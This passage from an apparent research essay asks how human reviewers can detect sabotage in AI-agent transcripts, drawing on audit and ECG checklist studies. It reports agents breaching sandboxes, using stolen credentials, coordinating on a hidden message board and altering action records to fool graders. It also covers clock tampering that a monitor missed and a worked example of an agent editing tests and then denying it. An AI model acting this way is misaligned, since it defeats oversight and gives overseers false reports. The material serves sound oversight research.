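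Bell and Carcello could separate fraudulent companies from honest ones by their risk factors, and none of the fraud studies described here found that fraudulent companies looked cleaner across a whole list. This is only partly reassuring, because researchers can study only the frauds that somebody exposed. A manager who avoided every warning sign might not appear in their data.

The usual reply to the adversary argument is that avoiding signs is difficult or risky and leaves other traces. The Alabama study gives some support to the first point, since some managers apparently decided that fraud was no longer worth the risk. The Hugging Face incident supports both points. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents crashed or lost the use of their tools while trying to alter records of their actions. Their preparations remained visible in the transcripts, and they often stated their aims in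 their written reasoning.

But these agents were trying to fool an automated grader, and the investigators saw no sign in the agents' reasoning that they wanted to deceive people. An agent that expected a human reader might be more careful. Wijk and colleagues also could not rule out having missed subtler alterations.

The risk of strategic deception is a good reason to favour strong signs and evidence the agent can't control, such as records that another system keeps. It is a weaker reason to abandon checklists, because a deceptive agent could also prepare an innocent-looking story for a reviewer who judges the whole case. Reckless agents are less likely to avoid the listed signs, since they have little reason to.

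### Would a list have covered the message board?

The Hugging Face incident also tests whether people can list the right signs in advance. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

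The table compares the agents' behaviour with a general list that a careful company might have written beforehand. The answers are inferences, and hindsight probably makes them too favourable to the list.

| What agents did | Would the list have included it? | What a tick would have left out |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the internet from a test without internet access | Very likely | Agents were sharing this access |
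| Used other people's login credentials | Very likely | Their main aim was to learn how the test was graded |
| Tried to alter records of their own actions | Likely | They wanted to fool a grader, not a person |
| Exchanged messages with agents outside their task | Possibly | Hundreds of agents were dividing up the work |
| Risked failing their own task to help the group | Unlikely | The group had goals of its own |

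A checklist would probably have shown that something was wrong, but it would have explained little. In Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), one of the investigators describes five things she had misjudged before the inquiry began: the scale of the incident, the amount of messaging, the agents' goals, their willingness to make sacrifices for one another, and their efforts to manipulate records. If a specialist who already knew about the attack didn't expect these things, someone writing a checklist a month earlier would probably have missed several of them.

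Strategic reasoning could have failed for the same reason. The agents that attacked Hugging Face already had a way to work out the answers to their tasks, and most wanted to learn more about the grader. Cotra had assumed that they were trying to steal the answers. A reviewer who started from that assumption might have spent days searching for stolen answers.

A simpler question about motive would have been more useful: which agents had no honest way to succeed? OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A company could put "the task may be impossible" on a checklist, but someone first has to see why an impossible task would give an agent a reason to cheat.

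Reading the cases also revealed differences that a checkbox could miss. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that some agents found the message board, recognised that the activity was wrong and refused to take part. A reviewer who ticked only "found the message board" would have treated them the same as the agents who joined the attack.

However, reading a single transcript as a whole would not have been enough. Each transcript recorded one agent's work, and the shared projects became clear only when the investigators traced messages between agents. The transcripts were also too long for people to read in full. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens. The investigators had AI models do much of the reading, using roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits.

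### The warning that people saw

People at OpenAI had noticed warning signs before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security tool detected unusual network activity, and the staff who responded traced it to agents using an improvised message board. According to OpenAI, those staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

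The agents' activity then caused an outage on July 4. Responders took an internal service offline after finding that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. But the leaders of the response did not recognise the significance of the message board. Testing resumed on July 7, and the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13.

This is evidence against relying on judgment of the whole case alone. Staff had found a strange and informative sign, interpreted it, and decided the test could continue. A written rule requiring a pause when agents communicate without authorisation might have prevented the attack.

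OpenAI has since introduced clearer rules on when to escalate, which teams must respond and who can stop a run. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. People still judge what happened, but they have less freedom to let the activity continue while they are unsure. The rule may also interrupt a lot of harmless work, and OpenAI does not give a figure for this.

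OpenAI acknowledges that a rule based on this incident would not cover every future one. It also says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That claim may overstate how well the monitors would detect a different kind of misconduct, because OpenAI had improved them for its later reviews using what it learned from the incident.

### Hindsight and disagreement

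Hindsight bias makes an event seem more predictable once people know it happened, so it can make the staff's decision to let the test continue look like an obvious mistake. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts the June alert in its headline, but in June the responders didn't know which alerts would matter. OpenAI hasn't published how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless, so outsiders can't calculate how informative this one was.

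OpenAI's accounts also differ. Its technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its public summary uses "should". *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* (2026) criticises the weaker wording and argues that nobody should dismiss agents messaging each other or reaching the internet. The criticism has some merit even without hindsight, because OpenAI had set up the test to prevent both. A fair reviewer would ask whether staff knew about this behaviour in June, not whether they could have foreseen an attack on another company.

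Readers can also disagree about a case after they know how it ended. In a case from Wijk and colleagues, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-sounding description. An AI model that analysed the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second model to check, and it suggested that the first may have overstated how concerning the behaviour was, partly because other agents had approved it. The investigators considered the behaviour plainly malicious and deceptive.

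Researchers noticed that their AI analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Human reviewers might do the same, especially if they try to understand an agent's reasons before checking its actions. A company that asks reviewers for an account of the case should therefore ask them to describe the agent's view and their own separately.

Simple agreement rates can make reviewers look more consistent than they are. If two reviewers each escalate a random 10% of transcripts, they will agree on 82% of them by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

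kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

When Simon and the second coder judged whether the auditors' suggestions were relevant, they agreed on 89.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.79, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But they knew what the fraud was, so two people trying to decide whether an agent meant to deceive would probably agree less often.

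Averaging several independent judgments can reduce random differences between reviewers, but not errors they share. Suppose a reviewer has a d′ of 0.5, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.64 if suspicion scores follow normal distributions. If three such reviewers make independent errors, their average score has an AUC of about 0.73. If half of the variance in their errors is shared, for instance because they all believe the same misleading summary, the AUC is only about 0.67, and adding more reviewers could not raise it above about 0.69.

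### Judging honesty without much experience

People who judge honesty unaided do little better than chance and tend to believe what they hear. In Bond and DePaulo's 2006 meta-analysis, they correctly classified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies. Assuming bell-curve distributions, this gives a d′ of about 0.20, or an AUC of roughly 0.56.

People in these experiments often had only a speaker's words and behaviour to go on. Transcript reviewers have an advantage because they can compare an agent's claims with the results of its actions. But the auditors who searched AI safety research for sabotage also had records to check, and their AUC was only 0.59. Access to the whole case helps little if reviewers don't know which parts to compare.

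Experience is the obvious remedy, but it is hard to get. Only about 9% of the auditors in Simon's experiment had encountered a material fraud in the previous three years. Transcript reviewers are probably even less likely to have seen a confirmed case of sabotage, and they won't necessarily learn what sabotage looks like by reading additional honest transcripts.

Simon's results are fairly encouraging for such reviewers. The auditors averaged less than three years' experience, yet the questions about goals helped them identify how the fraud might work. Those whose plans contained a smaller share of relevant procedures were also more willing to consult a fraud specialist, which suggests some could tell when they needed help. This result weakened when Simon included three participants excluded from the main analysis. If the pattern holds for transcript reviewers, one who cannot explain an agent's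 behaviour may still make a good decision by escalating the case.

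## How to build and test a checklist for reviewers

A checklist doesn't have to replace judgment of the whole case. Reviewers can judge the transcript first and then use a short list to look for what they missed. One such form would have six steps:

1. The reviewer reads the task and its limits, then the agent's actions and results, and only then its reasoning and final report.
2. The reviewer writes a short account of what the agent did and why, including the best innocent explanation, and estimates the probability of sabotage.
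3. The reviewer looks for a few listed signs and cites the step where each one appears.
4. The reviewer notes anything that the account doesn't explain.
5. The reviewer applies a fixed rule to decide whether to escalate.
6. The reviewer sees the AI monitor's score and gives a second answer.

The table gives the reason for each design choice. "Tested" means researchers have tried the feature on people, but not on people reviewing agent transcripts.

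| Design choice | Problem it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Few signs, with known likelihood ratios | Dilution | Partly tested, on auditors and on people judging lies |
| A blank never counts as innocence | Dilution | Inferred |
| Written account before the list | Anchoring | Partly tested, on doctors, with mixed results |
| Written account before the AI score | Anchoring | Tested on other decisions made with AI advice |
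| Cited evidence for each tick | Reduced vigilance | Inferred |
| Open item for anything unexplained | Stopping when the list is complete | Partly tested, on medical students |
| Fixed rule for combining ticks | Inconsistent weighing | Tested in many fields |
| One decisive sign is enough to escalate | Dilution | Inferred |

### Reading first and checking second

The best evidence on when to use a checklist comes from medicine, where researchers have tested diagnostic checklists on electrocardiograms (ECGs), tracings of the heart's electrical activity. Like a transcript, an ECG can contain a serious problem among many normal details. But nobody has altered the ECG to look healthy, so these experiments can't show how well a checklist works against deception.

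Sibbald, de Bruin and van Merrienboer (2013), in *Checklists improve experts' diagnostic decisions*, asked 15 cardiology fellows to read 12 difficult ECGs in their own way. The fellows then rechecked six without help and the other six with a five-item checklist. They corrected a net 19.2% of their errors with the checklist, compared with 1.8% without it. Rechecking with the checklist improved 19 readings and made four worse, while rechecking without it improved eight and made seven worse.

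The fellows always did the unaided recheck first, so practice may explain part of the difference. The list also contained mostly steps, such as calculating the heart rate, rather than warning signs. When the fellows used the list from the start on six new ECGs, the researchers found no sign that it harmed their readings. The experiment therefore supports checking with a list more than it supports leaving the list until last.

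A larger experiment found no clear benefit. In *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation* (2019), Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues randomly assigned 61 trainee doctors to recheck their readings using a similar list, questions about their own biases, or only an instruction to be careful. Error rates did not differ significantly between the groups. The trainees changed only 97 of 1,220 readings, and those 97 contained as many errors after the changes as before. The ECGs were easier than those in the 2013 study, which left less to correct. The experienced trainees made 0.60 errors per ECG, compared with 1.58 for the 2013 fellows.

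Half of the ECGs came with a misleading hint or contained a second, easily missed problem. The questions about bias did not help with these ECGs either, so adding an item such as "Am I anchoring on my first impression?" to a transcript form would probably help little. Changing the order in which reviewers see the evidence is more promising. Sibbald and colleagues also describe a 1999 experiment in which people made more errors when they worked through a list of ECG features before forming any hypothesis.

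The closest medical equivalent to a red-flag checklist also failed to help. Costa-Orvay, Martin-Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Use of Primary Care Checklists*, randomly assigned 31 paediatricians to read ten ECGs with or without a yes/no checklist of ten findings that point to conditions that can cause sudden death in children. Paediatricians with the list caught 72.5% of the dangerous ECGs and had a false alarm rate of 17%, compared with 79.2% and 20% for those without it. Neither difference was significant, and because the sample was small, the list's true effect on the share of dangerous ECGs caught could be anything from a fall of about 20 percentage points to a rise of about 7.

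*Diagnostic Errors*, a study of postgraduate trainees, found no significant benefit from lists of possible diagnoses. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, says lists with specific medical content often have small effects or help only some clinicians. A company should therefore expect a modest improvement from a good checklist, and should test the checklist before assuming it helps.

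The case for hiding the monitor's score until the end is somewhat stronger. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own. A company also can't measure what its reviewers add if they have already seen the score.

### Choosing the signs and reading the blanks

A first version of the list could contain four signs:

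- The agent's report contradicts the record of its actions.
- The agent broke a limit it had read about and did not tell the user.
- The agent altered or removed records of its own actions.
- The agent wrote that it would mislead someone.

The first three signs depend on comparing what the agent wrote with what it did, so they are harder for an agent to avoid than signs in its writing alone. They are only candidates until a company measures their likelihood ratios.

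A company can measure a ratio more precisely by checking many honest transcripts, which are easy to find. Suppose a sign appears in 30 of 100 sabotaged transcripts and in 1% of honest ones, a ratio of 30. If the company found the sign in 2 of 200 honest transcripts, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 7 to 120. If it found the sign in 20 of 2,000, the interval would narrow to about 18 to 51, without any more sabotaged transcripts.

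Reviewers lose little evidence if they are told to ignore blanks. Under Bayes' rule, a blank is weak evidence of honesty, because it means only that the reviewer didn't find the sign. Suppose the sign appears in 40% of sabotaged transcripts and 4% of honest ones, and reviewers notice it 60% of the time when it is present. They would then leave the box blank for 76% of sabotaged transcripts and 97.6% of honest ones. The ratio of these two rates is 0.78, so a blank lowers a 1% probability of sabotage only to about 0.8%. Ignoring blanks also prevents a long row of them from outweighing a strong sign.

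The form should still distinguish "looked and did not find" from "did not check", and ask where the reviewer looked. In an example from METR, an agent that had to make a program run faster altered the clock so that the scoring script would measure a thousandth of the real running time. An AI monitor gave the transcript a suspicion score of zero and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers. A reviewer could make the same mistake by leaving a box blank. If the reviewer has to name the files they checked, a colleague can see that the clock code isn't among them.

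Citing evidence takes time, and none of the experiments described here tested whether it improves verdicts. Even if it doesn't, the citations let the company check whether two reviewers who tick the same box are marking the same behaviour.

### Leaving room for what the list omits

Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, tested what happens when a checklist omits the correct diagnosis. They randomly assigned 90 medical students in Berlin to different ways of diagnosing six simulated patients who were short of breath. Some students received a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the correct one for only half of the patients.

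| What students worked with | Correct diagnoses | Average confidence (10 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 49% | 59 |
| Instruction to write down and rank every diagnosis considered | 53% | 65 |
| The same instruction and a list with the correct diagnosis | 75% | 73 |
| The same instruction and a list without the correct diagnosis | 43% | 68 |

The large improvement came only when the list contained the answer. The fall from 49% to 43% was not significant, but students became more confident with either list. Students with the list ordered about as many medical tests as students without it and spent longer on each patient, so the list did not cut their search short.

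The experiment also suggests that an open item alone may not be enough. The researchers had warned students that the list might be incomplete and told them to add other diagnoses. When the list lacked the correct diagnosis, 66% of the students' own notes still included it, close to the 69% for students who had only the instruction. But students with the list chose it as their final answer 43% of the time, compared with 53% for the instruction-only group. These differences may be due to chance, but they fit the idea that people favour listed answers even after thinking of a better one.

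The open item should therefore affect the decision. If a reviewer still can't explain an important action after a reasonable effort, the rule could require escalation even when none of the listed signs are present. This will produce false alarms, especially from new reviewers who find ordinary agent behaviour strange. A company can limit false alarms by having a second reviewer try to explain the action before it is escalated.

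### When one sign is enough

Whether a single sign justifies escalation depends on its likelihood ratio, the base rate and the cost of each kind of mistake. The minimum ratio is

ratio needed = (cost of a needless escalation ÷ cost of a missed case) × (honest transcripts ÷ sabotaged transcripts)

Suppose one in 1,000 transcripts under review contains sabotage, and missing a case is 50 times as bad as wasting an expert's time on a harmless transcript. A sign is then decisive if it is more than about 20 times (999 ÷ 50) as common in transcripts with sabotage as in those without, and a reviewer who sees it should escalate whether or not other signs are present. If only one transcript in 10,000 contained sabotage, the sign would need to be about 200 times as common.

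Even a decisive sign can leave sabotage unlikely. Suppose a report that contradicts the record appears in 20% of sabotaged transcripts and 0.5% of honest ones, a ratio of 40. If one transcript in 1,000 is sabotaged, finding such a report raises the probability of sabotage to about 4%. About 96% of these escalations would be false alarms, but a team reading 50 transcripts a week would have only about 13 a year.

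Weaker signs can still count if each is given points. The reviewer would escalate if the transcript contained a decisive sign, an unexplained action or enough weaker signs to reach a points threshold. The company should set this rule before the review begins, because a reviewer who could adjust it for each case would again be combining the signs by judgment.

### One transcript and three reviews

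An invented transcript shows how the methods can lead to different decisions. A user asks an agent to speed up a program that processes payments. The important steps are these:

- At step 6, the agent reads a rule that forbids changes to the test files.
- At step 85, one of 40 tests fails because a refund is 60 cents too low.
- At step 88, the agent edits the test script so that it accepts errors of up to one dollar. Before the edit, the limit was one cent.
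- At step 90, all 40 tests pass.
- At step 171, the agent lists the files it has changed, and the test script is among them.
- At step 174, the agent reports that the program is 30% faster, that every test passes and that nothing in the test files has changed.

The first reviewer has a generic list of ten warning signs, such as disabled logging, hidden files, internet access and use of another person's password. Only one applies, "edited a file outside its task". The company requires three ticks to escalate a transcript, so the reviewer does not escalate this one.

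The second reviewer reads without a checklist. Most of the work is competent, and the edit at step 88 could look like a sensible fix to an overly strict test. Whether the reviewer escalates depends on whether they remember the edit when they reach the report 86 steps later, so two careful people could easily reach different decisions.

The third reviewer uses the combined form, which requires them to write down which limits the agent knew about, what it changed and what it told the user. This puts steps 6, 88 and 174 side by side. The best innocent explanation is that the agent forgot the edit. Step 171 is evidence against this, because the agent listed the altered script there, three steps before denying the change. The reviewer ticks "report contradicts the record", cites the steps and escalates.

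The edit also fits the item "broke a limit it had read about and did not tell the user". Both ticks come from the same event, so a points rule should count only the stronger one. The rule doesn't establish whether the agent meant to do damage or was only trying to finish the task and look successful, so the expert still has to work that out.

Now suppose a second agent makes the same edit but tells the user about it.

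| Method | Agent that denies the edit | Agent that reports the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Generic tick list | One tick, cleared | One tick, cleared |
| Free reading | Depends on whether the reviewer connects the steps | Probably cleared |
| Combined form | Escalated as possible deception | Returned to the project's owner as a broken rule |

Lowering the first list's threshold to one tick would catch the agent that denied the edit, but it would also escalate the agent that was open about the edit. The combined form separates the two because it includes a question about the contradiction. The example was built around a contradiction, so it shows how the form could help but not how often it would.

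### Rules, colleagues and training

The procedure around a checklist can change how people rate a case. *The Effect of Audit Standards on Fraud Consultation and Auditor Judgment* (Gold, Knechel and Wallage, 2010) describes two experiments with 208 Dutch audit managers and partners. All read about an unexplained discrepancy in a furniture company's stock records. The warehouse manager hinted at manipulation, while the finance chief blamed a new computer system.

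Some auditors learned that if they found signs of fraud, they had to consult a fraud expert and follow the expert's advice. For the others, both were optional. The auditors then estimated the probability that the discrepancy indicated fraud and the probability that they would consult an expert.

| | Optional consultation | Mandatory consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: probability of consulting | 60.5% | 72.8% |
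| Experiment 1: probability of fraud | 58.1% | 65.6% |
| Experiment 2: probability of consulting | 57.7% | 82.1% |
| Experiment 2: probability of fraud | 59.8% | 69.0% |

The strict rule made auditors more willing to consult, as intended. It also raised their estimates of fraud, even though the discrepancy was the same. The effect on fraud estimates was clearer in the second experiment (p = .03) than in the first (p = .06).

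Gold and colleagues suggest that auditors raised their estimates to justify consulting. In line with this, the rule's effect on the estimates largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for willingness to consult. But each auditor gave both answers in the same sitting, so this analysis can't show which influenced the other. The experiments also can't show whether the higher estimates were more accurate, because the case had no known answer.

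If a company required escalation above a certain rated probability, reviewers could inflate their ratings in the same way, or lower them to avoid the extra work. This should be harder if the requirement depends on something another person can verify, such as a report that contradicts the record. The reviewers' ratings would then remain useful for measuring how well they judge.

The second experiment also varied the deadline. With eight days left instead of three months, partners and senior managers gave lower fraud estimates, while managers gave higher ones. The evidence for both changes was weak, but the result is still a reason not to give the final decision to anyone responsible for releasing a model on time.

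Working with colleagues may help people use a list, as it seems to have done in Alon and Dwyer's experiment. *Audit team brainstorming, fraud risk identification, and fraud risk assessment* found that teams thought of good new ideas during their discussion, beyond those members brought to it. But more structure isn't always better, since structured brainstorming technology can reduce performance, according to a research summary from the American Accounting Association.

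Two reviewers could each write an account of every transcript alone, then meet to discuss only the ones they disagree on. This would keep their first answers independent. No experiment described here tested this arrangement.

Short training can help people find red flags. In *Does Fraud Training Help Auditors Identify Fraud Risk Factors?* (2012), 369 experienced auditors worked through a simulated audit containing 15 planted red flags. The 143 who had attended a 30-minute session on fraud risk found more of them than the others did. But Pincus's experiment suggests that people can find more flags without judging fraud better. In training, reviewers should therefore also practice deciding what a flag means, with honest transcripts that contain the same flag.

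### Planted cases and keeping the list up to date

Reviewers see real sabotage so rarely that a company can't tell from their ordinary work whether they would catch it. The company can partly solve this problem by planting transcripts with known misconduct in the normal queue and recording how many the reviewers escalate.

Suppose five reviewers read 2,600 transcripts a year between them, and the company adds 130 planted cases. If they catch 70% of the planted cases, the 95% confidence interval for the team's hit rate is about 62% to 78%, which is narrow enough to judge the procedure. Each reviewer would see only 26 planted cases, so the interval for a reviewer who catches 70% would be about 52% to 88%, which is too wide to rank the reviewers.

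The company should also plant transcripts of honest behavior that looks suspicious, such as an agent openly working around a broken tool. Otherwise reviewers could improve their results by escalating anything strange. As GovAI points out, synthetic attacks are informative only if they resemble real ones. Planted cases also raise the base rate, which may inflate the measured hit rate.

A checklist needs maintenance as well as testing. *More Than a Tick Box* (Burian, Clebone and colleagues, 2018) divides the life of a medical checklist into five stages: conception, design, testing, introduction with training, and continuing evaluation that may lead to its retirement. The paper reports growing complaints of "checklist fatigue" and attributes many problems to poor design, weak training, and lists that repeat other checks or don't fit how people work. Its framework is guidance drawn from the literature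 rather than from experiments.

In a checklist for transcript reviewers, the items most likely to be redundant are signs that the AI monitor already uses to select cases. The company should remove such an item unless it still distinguishes sabotaged from honest transcripts among those the monitor selects.

Signs can also lose their value when a new model behaves differently. A company could recalculate each ratio whenever it deploys a new agent and remove items whose ratio has fallen close to 1. It shouldn't remove an item just because reviewers seldom tick it, since a decisive sign may appear only once in several years. Mitchell and colleagues recommend training people to recognise fatigue and rotating them between tasks, which would help with the boredom that redesigning the list can't remove.

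### The missing experiment

To find out whether a checklist helps transcript reviewers, researchers would have to randomly assign reviewers to different methods and compare their verdicts on transcripts with known answers. Three groups would be enough, with one reading freely, one using a generic tick list and one using the combined form. All groups should get the same pool of transcripts, the same amount of time and equally long training. Otherwise the form's users might do better because of the extra attention they received.

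The main comparison would be between free reading and the combined form. If reviewers caught 60% of sabotaged transcripts with free reading, detecting a rise to 75% with the combined form would take about 150 independent judgments of sabotaged transcripts in each group. This assumes an 80% chance of detecting a rise of that size and a 5% risk of a false positive in a two-sided test.

Detecting a rise in false alarms from 20% to 30% would take a larger sample, about 290 judgments of honest transcripts in each group. Thirty reviewers per group could provide enough judgments of both kinds if each read five sabotaged and ten honest transcripts. At 90 minutes per transcript, the three groups would spend about 2,000 hours reading.

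That is a minimum, because one person's judgments are not fully independent. Statisticians multiply the sample by a "design effect":

design effect = 1 + (judgments per reviewer − 1) × correlation between them

Costa-Orvay and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.013 between referral decisions made by the same paediatrician. Transcript reviewers may differ more from one another, since some are much more suspicious than others. If the correlation is 0.1 and each reviewer sees five sabotaged transcripts, the design effect is 1.4 and each group would need 42 reviewers. Judgments of the same transcript will also resemble one another, so the pool should contain many different cases rather than the same five for every reviewer.

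METR's MALT dataset (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) could supply some of the transcripts. It contains 10,919 from 21 models working on software and research tasks, and 7,179 of the transcripts are public.

| Type of transcript | Number in the full collection |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking without instructions to misbehave | 103 |
| Instructed misconduct, such as sabotage or deliberate underperformance | 1,505 |
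| Honest, checked by a person | 1,014 |
| Presumed honest, not checked individually | 8,229 |

An experiment should use only the honest transcripts that a person has checked. METR estimates that 6% of the unchecked ones are mislabeled, which would be about 490 transcripts. A reviewer who correctly flagged one of these would appear to have raised a false alarm.

The sabotaged transcripts have a more serious limitation. Researchers instructed a model to misbehave, then had another model edit its reasoning to remove mentions of the instruction. In one case, "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". Anyone who read that sentence would catch the agent, with or without a checklist. METR also says the instructed examples are often obvious and the collection has no severe examples of a model underperforming without being told to.

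Hiding the agent's reasoning from reviewers would make the test harder, but METR suspects that some deliberate underperformance leaves no trace in an agent's actions, and reviewers can't fairly be expected to find it there. Experts who know which transcripts contain sabotage could first select those with enough evidence in the actions. The results would then apply only to sabotage that a person could detect.

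The honest transcripts should also resemble the ones reviewers see at work, which a monitor has already flagged. A monitor with a 5% false alarm rate would flag only about 50 of the 1,014 checked honest transcripts, so the researchers would probably need more from elsewhere. At that false alarm rate, METR's best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of deliberate underperformance. The researchers should also score their own transcripts with a current monitor, because human reviewers might improve with a checklist and still do worse than the monitor.

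Each reviewer should estimate the probability of sabotage and decide whether to escalate. The researchers could then report both error rates and the AUC, and check whether reviewers without the checklist would have caught as many cases as those with it, at the same false alarm rate, just by lowering their threshold. They should also report how long each method took, since reviewers who finish sooner can read more transcripts.

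A laboratory experiment with sabotage in a third of the transcripts can't show how well a checklist works after reviewers have spent months reading honest ones. A company could test this by planting cases of misconduct and randomly assigning each incoming transcript to free reading or the combined form. Each reviewer should use only one method, to limit carry-over between the two. At 130 planted cases a year, collecting 150 for each method would take more than two years. Planting four times as many would shorten this to about seven months, but reviewers would then see misconduct in roughly one transcript in six, and the results would be less informative about how they work when misconduct is rare.
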